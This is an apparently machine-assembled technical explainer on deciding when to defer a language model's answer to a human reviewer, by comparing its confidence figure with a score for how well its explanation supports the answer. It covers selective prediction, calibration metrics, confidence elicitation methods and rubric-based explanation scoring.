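# Deferring to a human when a model's confidence and its explanation do not match

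## Confidence, explanations and deferral: the background

A language model can return an answer with a confidence figure, which estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and an explanation, which gives reasons for the answer. An organisation can use the confidence figure to decide which answers to release directly and which to have a person check first. The rule for this decision is called a gate, and passing a case to a person instead of releasing the model's answer is called deferral. The simplest gate is a confidence threshold, which might defer every case below 80%. Another kind of gate also uses the explanation, and defers when confidence is high but the explanation does not support the answer.

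*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes an example from a test of common sense. The question was what committing murder could prevent someone from doing, and the options included "go to jail" and "find god". The model wrote that murder does not prevent a person from going to jail and probably causes it, but then chose "go to jail". The answer key has "find god". If the model had given its choice 95% confidence, a gate with an 80% threshold would have released the answer without human review. A gate that compared the confidence with the explanation would have sent the case to a person, who would have needed only a few seconds to find the contradiction. *CASE* (2026) contains a similar failure, in which the model reasons that nobody can determine a person's exact age from the information given, then picks one of the offered options anyway.

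Models also give bad explanations for right answers, so such cases make deferral attractive without showing that it works. *CoRA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a science question whose right answer is the swallow. The model chose the swallow with near-perfect confidence, but its explanation included the claim that bats lay eggs. A gate that defers when explanations are weak might well send this case to a reviewer, who would leave the answer unchanged.

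### Answering, abstaining and deferring

In selective prediction, a system answers some cases and abstains on the rest. In deferral, it hands the cases it abstains on to another decision-maker. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) gives the example of a maths tutor that runs on a pupil's own device and must either answer a question or pass it to the teacher.

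The idea of deferral comes from machines that read print. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated reading worn and badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory. The machine could reject a character instead of guessing, and one of Chow's criteria was to minimize the error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) set out the best rejection rule and a general relation between the two rates.

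That early work assumed that the designer knows the probability distributions behind the data. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dropped this assumption and described a selective system by two numbers, coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls these accepted errors "silent" failures. Lowering coverage usually lowers risk, and the risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

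Ten invented cases, in order of confidence, are enough to draw one by hand.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |

With no gate, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 30% (3/10). A threshold of 0.70 defers cases 9 and 10, which lowers coverage to 80% and leaves one error among eight released answers, a selective risk of 12.5%. Raising the threshold further at first defers only correct answers and leaves the error in case 3, so selective risk rises from 1/8 to 1/3. It falls to zero only when the threshold exceeds 0.95, where the model answers just two of the ten cases.

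Curves from real systems can be much better than this. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, set a confidence threshold for trained image classifiers to keep selective risk below a target with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network was wrong about 6.5% of the time at full coverage. It still answered 85% of the test images with a target of 2%, and 79% with a target of 1%. Its errors were mostly on low-confidence images, which a threshold can filter out.

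*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested gates that use entropy, a measure of how widely a model's possible answers spread. Entropy measures uncertainty, which *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines over the whole distribution of possible outputs, as distinct from confidence, the likelihood of one particular answer. On biomedical questions, the entropy gates for one model, Ministral 8B, could not bring the error rate down to 15% at any useful coverage. Phillips and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to confidently wrong answers, where the model gives much the same false answer every time. Adding a second signal, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal state, lowered the achievable error rate. The classifier does not read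 explanations, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so this is encouraging but limited evidence that a second signal can find errors the first one misses.

In theory, a confidence threshold is not always the best possible gate. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the noise-free case, where at least one of the candidate classifiers makes no mistakes. In that case, the best zero-error gate rejects every input on which the classifiers that fit the training data disagree, and thresholding a confidence score does not produce that gate.

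*SelectiveNet* (2019) describes two common ways to set a working point: fix the coverage and minimise the risk, or fix the risk and maximise the coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) also includes a third, which assigns a penalty to each error and each rejection.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence scores can be good in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Formally, E[Z | C] = C, where C is the confidence and Z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

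Geifman and El-Yaniv require a confidence score to rank answers well, but not to give true probabilities, because a gate depends on the ranking. A model that gives 80% for every question and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated but useless for a gate. A threshold of 80% or lower releases everything, and a higher one defers everything. Any coverage in between would require picking cases at random, and the error rate among the released answers would stay at 20%. By contrast, a model that gives 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one is badly calibrated if it is wrong more than occasionally, yet a threshold of 98.5% separates its right and wrong answers perfectly.

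A mismatch gate uses the difference between confidence and an explanation score, so their actual values matter as well as their order. If a model gives 95% confidence for everything, the difference ranks cases by explanation score alone, and confidence no longer helps decide which cases to defer.

Papers in this area report three measures:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers in each.
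- The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination improve it.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. As Zollo and colleagues note, it does not measure calibration.

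The ten cases contain 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 of them, so AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. The Brier score is 0.17, and case 3 alone contributes more than half of it. The model that always gives 80% has an ECE of zero, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.16. Its Brier score is slightly better than the score for the ten cases, and it is right more often, but no threshold on its confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

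Some real models come close to the extreme of always reporting the same confidence. Xiong and colleagues report that Gemma 2 9B, before any further training, answered 51.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 46.9 percentage points. Figures like these result when a model is nearly certain of almost every answer but right only about half the time. Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to its chosen option, not a figure it writes out.

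### Four combinations

A model's confidence can be high or low, and its explanation can be strong or weak, so there are four combinations. The table shows how each of two gates handles them on its own.

| | Strong explanation | Weak explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | Confidence gate releases; mismatch gate releases | Confidence gate releases; mismatch gate defers |
| **Low confidence** | Confidence gate defers; mismatch gate releases | Confidence gate defers; mismatch gate releases |

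A mismatch gate is designed to catch answers with high confidence and a weak explanation, which a low-confidence gate misses. Xiong and colleagues, who use the mismatch as a penalty in training, define it as max(C − Q, 0), where C is the model's confidence and Q is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the explanation supports the chosen answer. Confidence of 0.95 with Q of 0.20 gives a mismatch of 0.75. Confidence of 0.50 gives a mismatch of zero whether Q is 0.50 or 0.90. Nobody should therefore run a mismatch gate alone, because it would release answers in which the model had low confidence.

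Errors with high confidence and a strong explanation escape both gates, and they may be very common. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) gave mammograms to four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model for a category from BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to report their assessment, along with a confidence score and a one-sentence explanation. On the first dataset, both the answer and the explanation gave wrong categories in 56% to 92% of the readable cases, depending on the model. Fewer than 5% had a wrong answer with a right explanation. Average confidence in the chosen answer stayed near 90 to 100 out of 100, even after the experimenters replaced the mammogram with a blank image or an unrelated photograph. These models were weak at the task (none did better than always guessing the most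 common category), so the percentages will not apply to stronger ones. On the second dataset, however, one of the same models, Lingshu-7B, gave a wrong answer but the right category in its explanation in 55% of cases, so a mismatch gate would have had many errors to catch.

The number of errors in the top row also depends on how confidence is measured. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers with very high confidence are concentrated in competition mathematics under one measure and in legal questions under another.

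### What "weak" can mean

An explanation can fail in several ways, and a gate that checks for one of them may miss the others. Coherence means that the steps fit together and lead to the answer, which they do not in the murder example. Grounding means that the claims are true to the input or to the facts, which the claim about egg-laying bats is not. Faithfulness means that the explanation reports what actually produced the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) follows the researchers Jacovi and Goldberg in separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is only how convincing the explanation is to a reader. Correctness is a property of the answer, not of the explanation.

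One exam from the mammography study shows how correctness, coherence and grounding can differ. The label was BI-RADS 0, which means that the radiologist needs more images before deciding. InternVL3-8B correctly answered 0, but its explanation was incoherent because it described a normal breast, which belongs to category 1. MedGemma-4B also described a normal breast and answered 1, which is wrong but follows from the description. "Normal" does not fit the label, so both explanations look poorly grounded. A gate that scored coherence alone would have sent the correct answer to a radiologist and released the wrong one.

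Nam and colleagues could not tell whether the explanations were faithful, that is, whether they reflected how the models reached their decisions. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a case in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options of a question three times. Before the reasoning began, a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity) had already given option B a probability of more than 90%. The written steps may have been orderly and the answer right, but they probably do not show how the model reached it. Detecting this takes experiments on the model, because reading the text is not enough. It is also not obvious that a gate should send a case to a reviewer because the explanation is unfaithful, since the answer may still be good.

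### The comparison that matters

Suppose that in the ten-case example a judge, a second model that scores explanations, gives Q = 0.20 to case 3, 0.30 to case 2 and 0.35 to case 10. In the other cases, Q is at most 0.05 below the confidence. A reviewer has time for three cases. The confidence gate sends the reviewer cases 8, 9 and 10 and catches two of the three errors. The mismatch gate sends cases 2, 3 and 10 and also catches two, including the confident error in case 3, but it misses case 9. Sending cases 3, 9 and 10 would catch all three. But these scores are invented, and if the judge had given case 3 full marks, its explanation would not have helped to catch the error.

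At the same number of human reviews, does a deferral rule that uses the model's explanation catch more errors than one that uses confidence alone? If the number of reviews differs, a count of errors caught means little, because any rule can catch more errors by sending more cases to people. Chow's 1957 criterion likewise fixes the rejection rate and then compares the errors that remain.

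## Getting a confidence figure from the model

The person building the gate can get a confidence figure by asking the model for one, calculating one from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, or running the model several times and counting how often the answers agree. These methods need different amounts of computation and different levels of access to the model, and they can give very different figures for the same answer.

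### Asking the model

The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a confidence number together. In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues asked for a letter from A to D and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 means a random guess among the four options. When asked for a single number, the model may consider only the answer it has already chosen. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) includes two prompts that also ask about alternatives. One asks for two candidate answers with a probability for each. The other asks for probabilities across several candidates that add up to 1, so a higher probability for the chosen answer leaves less for the others.

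A model can state its confidence in words instead of numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model ten labels to choose from, ranging from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). The model chooses a label in a separate call, which shows it the question and the answer it gave.

Asking for a confidence figure works with any model that returns text. It takes a few extra tokens (words or pieces of words) or one short extra call. Sometimes the reply contains no readable figure. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) found that this happened with 18.8% of right answers and 10.1% of wrong ones. A gate that deferred every case without a figure would therefore have sent reviewers a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

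### Reading token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the builder can read the probability of the chosen letter. For longer answers, *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives a common formula, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which stops long answers from scoring low just because they are long. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes another method, P(True), in which the builder asks the model whether the answer is correct and reads the probability of the token "true".

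Raw token probabilities are often too high. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, corrected them by dividing the log-probabilities of the options by a constant fitted on separate questions with known answers. The constants ranged from 3.4 to 7.8. With a constant of 5, probabilities of 99% and 1% for two options become about 71% and 29%.

Reading probabilities takes almost no extra compute, but many providers do not expose them. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message indicating that log-probabilities are not available for reasoning models. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting them with reasoning switched off, but losing them again when requesting output in a fixed data format. A user of Google's models reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini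 models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them and the two later models did not. These are users' reports about particular versions, so a builder should test the model they plan to use. With an open-weight model, the builder can read the probabilities directly.

A confidence figure taken from token probabilities also depends on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed the text before it, using five open models and four sets of questions. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, moving from below to above that of the models' stated confidence, which stayed at 0.70. A builder should read the token score after the prompt that produced the answer and then rescale it, because it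 was too high there in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

### Sampling several answers

Sampling also needs only text. The builder runs the same question several times with some randomness, takes the most common answer, and uses the share of runs that gave it as the confidence figure. Each run takes as much computation as the original answer, so a reasoning model has to produce a full reasoning trace every time. A small number of runs allows only a few possible figures; with two runs, the figure is either 1 or 0.5. If the model makes the same mistake in every run, the wrong answer gets a confidence figure of 1.

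*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement with stated confidence in three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. It also averages the two. If two runs both answer B, with stated confidence of 90% and 80%, agreement is 1, average stated confidence is 0.85, and the combined score is 0.925. If the second run answers C instead and the tie goes to B, agreement drops to 0.5, only the first run's stated confidence of 0.90 counts, and the combined score drops to 0.70.

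The table gives the AUROC of each method.

| Tasks | Stated, 1 run | Stated, 8 runs | Agreement, 2 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Combined, 2 runs | Combined, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

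Two runs using both signals ranked answers better than eight runs using either signal alone. Ranking was weakest in law, at 0.574 for a single stated figure and 0.654 for two runs combined. Del and colleagues measured only how well the scores rank answers, so a builder would have to calibrate the combined score before using it in a mismatch gate.

Some published figures for sampling cannot be achieved in practice. Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples from Gemma 3 4B, but it measures confidence by counting how many samples were correct, which requires the answer key.

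### How good stated confidence is now

ConfidenceBench, the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that models cannot train on them. The questions cover spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times.

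Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse: Claude Opus 4.1 (0.191), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.213), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.227), Claude Sonnet 4 (0.251) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.367). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

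A random guesser is wrong three times out of four, so its outcomes are easier to forecast than those of a model that is right 60% or 70% of the time. Losing to the guesser is therefore less serious than it sounds. For a gate, a more useful comparison is between each model and a constant forecast of its own average accuracy, *p*. That constant has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) and cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.1 lost to the guesser but beat its own constant, which would have scored about 0.220. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 76.0% of the questions, so its constant would have scored about 0.182, far worse than the model's actual 0.103. Gemini 2.5 Pro only matched its constant. Its figures may still rank answers usefully, because overconfidence can cancel out good ranking in a Brier score, but ConfidenceBench does not report AUROC, which measures ranking.

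The questions are few and deliberately awkward, and all three companies have since released newer models. The more lasting result is that stated confidence was informative in some commercial models and badly misleading in others.

### Saturation

Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence figures were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Many smaller models use only the top of the scale, a failure known as saturation. Cacioli's saturation study tested seven open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on 524 trivia questions each. On average, 91.7% of the readable figures were 95% or higher. Two of the models never gave a figure below 50%.

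When confidence figures saturate, a threshold can divide the cases in only a few places. Suppose a model gives 100% confidence to 600 cases out of 1,000, 95% to another 320, and lower figures to the remaining 80, and reviewers have time for 200 cases. Deferring every case below 95% sends them 80, while deferring every case below 100% sends them 400. To send exactly 200, the builder would have to pick 120 of the 320 cases at random, and within that group the gate is no better than a spot check. Rescaling the figures cannot help, because any formula that turns 95% into 70% does so for all 320 cases.

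AUROC can be above chance even when a model's confidence is at the ceiling for most answers. The seven models scored between 0.53 and 0.68, but most of their margin above chance came from the few answers with confidence below the ceiling.

A model can contain information about its own errors even when the confidence it states is nearly always the maximum. In Cacioli's work on Gemma 3 4B, 97.7% of the stated figures were at the maximum, and their AUROC was 0.554. On the same questions, the entropy of the first answer token had an AUROC of 0.701, and a probe on the model's internal activity had one of 0.805.

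Replacing the numeric scale with labels did not help the seven small models. With a ten-label prompt, the accuracy of five of them on the trivia questions fell from 59–76% to below 5%. The prompt told the model to rate "the answer above" without reasoning or explanation. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* uses almost the same wording, but in a separate call after the answer. Part of the drop may have come from giving that instruction before there was an answer to rate.

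Reasoning models also report mostly high confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had confidence below 0.5, and confidence clustered at the top of the scale for both right and wrong answers.

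They also derived a minimum penalty for this miscalibration. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and its stated confidence is always at least *δ* away from *p*, its expected Brier score is at least *p*(1 − *p*) + *δ*². For a question that the model gets right 40% of the time, stating 40% confidence gives an expected score of 0.24, while always stating at least 90% gives an expected score of at least 0.49.

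Training one of the models with a reward for accurate confidence lowered its calibration error but did not raise its AUROC. Wang and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning barely adjusts confidence values that the model rarely produces. After the training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests than on the easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

### What stated confidence predicts

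Kumaran tested whether a model's stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. In phase 1, the model answered a question and then, in a separate call, stated its confidence in that answer, without being told of any further decision. In phase 2, the model saw the question and its answer again, and chose either to give the answer to a user or to abstain. Kumaran could then test how well the stated confidence predicted both whether the answer was right and whether the model would abstain.

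The main tests used four models without reasoning traces (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) on two sets of multiple-choice questions. For predicting correctness, the ranges of AUROC were:

- 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated as one of ten labels
- 0.50 to 0.68 for confidence stated as a number
- 0.62 to 0.80 for calibrated token probability, which beat both kinds of stated confidence in all eight combinations of model and question set.

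The 0.50 comes from a saturated case, in which more than 98% of Gemma 4's figures were 100.

Stated confidence predicted whether the model would later abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran measures this difference with the decision–truth gap, which is the AUROC for predicting abstention minus the AUROC for predicting correctness. The gap ran from +0.05 to +0.26 for stated confidence labels, but the median gap for calibrated token probability was only +0.02.

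This gap could arise even if confidence is only an imprecise estimate of correctness, because confidence will predict abstention almost perfectly if the model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of label-based confidence that calibrated token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness, at 0.49. When the part of token probability that label-based confidence could predict was removed instead, the remainder still predicted correctness, at 0.69. If token probability is an adequate stand-in for the model's evidence, as this test assumes, part of stated confidence reflects how readily the model commits to its answer and does not indicate whether the answer is right.

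Internal activity in Gemma 4 is consistent with this interpretation. A probe could predict the model's next choice with an AUROC of 0.94 right after the answer, before the phase 2 prompt. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

Kumaran then ran four reasoning models on four sets of questions, and included the reasoning trace when asking for confidence. The decision–truth gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. But token probability lost its advantage over stated confidence, which predicted correctness better in four of the seven combinations where both were available. With Qwen 3 235B on one set of ten-option questions, stated confidence scored 0.70 and token probability scored 0.54. According to Kumaran, this is because a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread along the trace, and the model has often settled on an answer before the final probabilities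 are read.

The choice of source therefore depends on whether the model produces a reasoning trace. If it doesn't, calibrated token probability is the better figure where the provider exposes it. Stated confidence is at least competitive for models that do produce a trace, and a second run improves it.

Asking the model directly whether to defer does not avoid the problem. When prompted to be cautious on the four-option questions, GPT-4o abstained on 85% of its wrong answers but also on 65% of its right ones. A more neutral prompt cut its overall abstention rate from 72% to 35%.

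### Asking in a separate step

Kumaran's models stated their confidence in a separate call and still ranked their answers poorly. Some evidence suggests that separating the two steps helps, even though it doesn't fully solve the problem. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared two prompts. One asked the model how confident it was of answering a question correctly, without solving it. The other asked it to solve the question and state its confidence in the same response.

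For each prompt, Miao and Ungar found the direction in the model's internal activity that separates high from low stated confidence, and the direction that separates high from low accuracy. They then measured how well the two align, from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). The alignment reached +0.26 when the model only stated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it reasoned and stated its confidence together. They call this the reasoning contamination effect and conclude that combining the two tasks worsens calibration.

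This comparison is based on the internal activity of one model, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it is indirect evidence about calibration in deployed systems. The separate prompt also has the model state its confidence without solving the question. That confidence can reflect how hard the question is, but not a slip in the particular answer a gate has to judge.

The results from Del and colleagues apply more directly to reasoning models, and they show little difference between asking for confidence along with the answer and asking for it in a second pass over the whole reasoning trace. Asking along with the answer gave AUROCs of 0.732 in mathematics, 0.772 in science and 0.700 in humanities. The second pass gave 0.704, 0.762 and 0.718.

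For models without a reasoning trace, asking for confidence in a separate call after the answer is a sensible default. The confidence prompt then cannot affect the answer, so the builder can reword the prompt without changing the answers under test. With a reasoning model, it is probably better to spend the money on a second run than on a second pass over the trace.

### Checks before using a figure

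The builder needs a few hundred past cases from the actual task, with known answers, and should first check the spread of the confidence figures. Cacioli's screen rejects a signal if it has fewer than three distinct values, or if more than 95% of the figures fall on the same side of 50%. It also rejects a signal if at least 95% of wrong answers have confidence of 50% or more, provided the sample is large enough to establish this. The 50% line is too rigid for deciding which cases go to a human, because figures that all lie above it can still rank right answers above wrong ones. It makes more sense to try thresholds that would send reviewers no more cases than they can handle, and count the cases and errors that fall below each one.

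AUROC has to be measured on the task where the confidence figure will be used, because it varies widely between subjects. In tests by Del and colleagues, a single stated confidence figure had an AUROC of 0.792 in engineering and 0.574 in law. Small samples also make the measurement imprecise. If the model answers 200 cases and gets 30 wrong, a measured AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.79.

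The last check is to reword the confidence prompt and see whether the same cases still fall below the threshold. Comparing averages is not enough, because average confidence can stay stable while the ranking of cases changes. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy on a hard ten-option test, and that models stayed overconfident under a differently worded prompt. But when Kumaran asked for confidence in the same answers as labels and as numbers, the rank correlation between the two was at most 0.51, and only 0.03 for Gemma 3 27B on the ten-option questions. A gate that used one format would have deferred largely different cases from a gate that used the other.

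Kim and Kang found that a model's stated confidence also changed with the wording of a correct answer. When they supplied the answers themselves, stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

A builder should repeat all these checks after changing models, since a newer model can be worse. In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a higher (worse) Brier score than either of the Gemini 2.5 models.

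## Scoring the explanation

A mismatch gate needs an explanation score, Q, as well as a confidence figure. Q usually comes from a judge that reads the explanation. The builder has to decide which faults the judge should look for and then check that the judge can find them.

### What a score can measure

Suppose a model is asked how much rice ten people need if a recipe for four uses 300 g. The options are 600, 700, 750 and 900 g. The model writes, "Four people need 300 g, so each person needs 70 g. Ten people therefore need 700 g." It answers 700 g with 95% confidence. The explanation uses the figures in the question, its steps fit together, and the answer follows from them. Its only error is in the division, because 300 g divided by four is 75 g.

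Now suppose the model divides correctly, works out that ten people need 750 g, and answers 700 g anyway. The steps are correct, but the answer does not follow from them. To catch both this error and the earlier division error, a judge has to check the steps and also whether the answer follows from them.

Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, studied which properties of reasoning steps are associated with right answers. Six experts in mathematics teaching labelled every step of 200 model-written solutions for relevance and coherence. A step is relevant if it addresses a necessary part of the problem, and coherent if it follows from the steps before it. Half of the solutions contained at least one invalid step. Among these flawed solutions, on grade-school problems, 52% of those whose steps were all relevant and coherent still reached the right answer,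 compared with 24% of those with any irrelevant or incoherent step.

The comparison covers only about 50 flawed solutions, all from older models built for mathematics. Nearly half of the flawed solutions with full marks for relevance and coherence ended in a wrong answer, so a gate that scored only those two properties would have released them. A gate that required every step to be correct would send reviewers some answers that need no change, because some solutions with right final answers contained several wrong steps.

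The style of an explanation is a poor guide to whether the answer is right, at least outside mathematics. Xiong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from surface features of the explanation, such as its length, hedging words, digits and signs of backtracking. For three models without further training, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.82 on mathematical word problems, but only between 0.54 and 0.59 on medical exam questions. In medicine, a useful score has to come from a judge that can check the explanation's claims.

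### A rubric

Xiong and colleagues get Q from a judge that follows a rubric. The judge sees the question, the options, the explanation, the chosen answer and sometimes background facts. It does not see the correct answer, so it cannot compare the choice with an answer key.

Six axes of the rubric apply to every subject:

- format validity: whether the response contains an answer that a program can read
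- task understanding, with a weight of 0.20
- evidence grounding, 0.30
- inference coherence, 0.20
- answer bridge, the link from the explanation to the chosen answer, 0.25
- structure, 0.05.

Two more axes depend on the subject. For mathematics, they cover the computation and how the explanation sets up the quantities. For medicine, they cover the medical facts and how the explanation applies them to the patient.

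The judge gives each axis a label, which a program converts to a number from 0 to 1. If the response has no readable answer, Q is zero. Otherwise:

Q = 0.75 × general score + 0.25 × task score − P

The general score is the weighted sum of the other five general axes, and the task score is the plain average of the two subject axes. P is a penalty for severe structural failure or unsupported reasoning. The program then limits Q to between 0 and 1.

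The score depends heavily on the judge. Three judges applied the rubric to the same explanations by Ministral 3 8B, a small open model that answered 65% of a set of medical exam questions correctly. The average Q was 0.81 with GPT-OSS 20B as the judge, 0.89 with Qwen 3 32B and 0.95 with Llama 3.1 70B.

Q measures support for the chosen answer, so it does not have to match accuracy. But an average Q of 0.95 means that wrong answers also scored high on average. Even if every right answer had a Q of 1, the wrong ones would have to average at least 0.85. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the average mismatch on wrong answers could be at most 0.15. With GPT-OSS 20B as the judge, the same calculation allows an average mismatch of up to 0.53. A threshold fitted with one judge could therefore be useless with another.

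Xiong and colleagues treat Q as a proxy and leave the comparison with human ratings to future work. The three judges' scores therefore show how much the judges differ, but not which of them scores most like a careful human reader.

### Several explanations of one question

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, sampled several explanations of each question instead of scoring just one. Their method has four steps:

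1. The model writes a number of explanations, five in the main tests.
2. The model sees the question as a premise and an explanation as a hypothesis, and judges whether the hypothesis is correct. The probability of "true" becomes the explanation's weight, which they call its entailment probability.
3. The model answers the question again with that explanation in the prompt, and the builder reads the probability of each option.
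4. The score for an option is the weighted average of its probabilities across all the explanations.

The score of answer *a* to question *q* is Σ ρₙ p(*a* | *q*, eₙ) / Σ ρₙ, where ρₙ is the weight of explanation eₙ. Suppose four sampled explanations of the rice question contain the correct division, and each has a weight of 0.9 and gives 750 g a probability of 1. The fifth contains the bad division, has a weight of 0.1 and gives 700 g a probability of 1. The score for 700 g is 0.1 / (4 × 0.9 + 0.1), or about 0.03. Without the weights, it would be 0.20.

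A simpler weight would be the explanation's likelihood, measured as the average log-probability of its tokens. Becker and Soatto tested this by telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain why a given answer could be correct, using both right and wrong answers. The two sets of explanations had almost the same range of likelihoods, so an explanation for a wrong answer could be nearly as probable as one for the right answer.

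Entailment probability did somewhat better, because some explanations for wrong answers had distinctly low values. But the wording of the check mattered, since asking whether the text was the most likely explanation, or whether it completely described the question, did not separate the two sets.

On average over five sets of questions, the full method ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the alternatives. With GPT-4 Turbo, its AUROC was 0.859, compared with 0.801 for counting how often sampled answers agreed. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gain was only about 0.01. Most of the method's performance probably came from sampling explanations and answering again, not from judging the explanations. When Becker and Soatto weighted every explanation from GPT-3.5 Turbo equally, the average AUROC was 0.805, and the entailment weights raised it only to 0.811. The entailment weights helped on medicine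 and law but slightly hurt on common sense and on a test of popular misconceptions.

These models are old, and the method needs token probabilities that many providers now withhold. It also produces a confidence figure for the answer, not a score for the explanation the user will see. A builder who wants Q for one explanation could use either its entailment probability from step 2 or the probability in step 3 that it leads to the released answer. In the rice example with the bad division, the first would be 0.1 because the explanation is false, and the second would be 1 because the explanation leads directly to the answer.

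Agreement among explanations does not guarantee that they are good. Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, turned 20 sampled explanations per question into graphs and measured how similar the graphs were. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, closer agreement was associated with less faithful explanations. The test used 20 questions per dataset and measured faithfulness, not the accuracy of the answers. The result is still a reason not to use agreement as Q, because a model can repeat the same bad shortcut every time.

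### Labelling the break between explanation and answer

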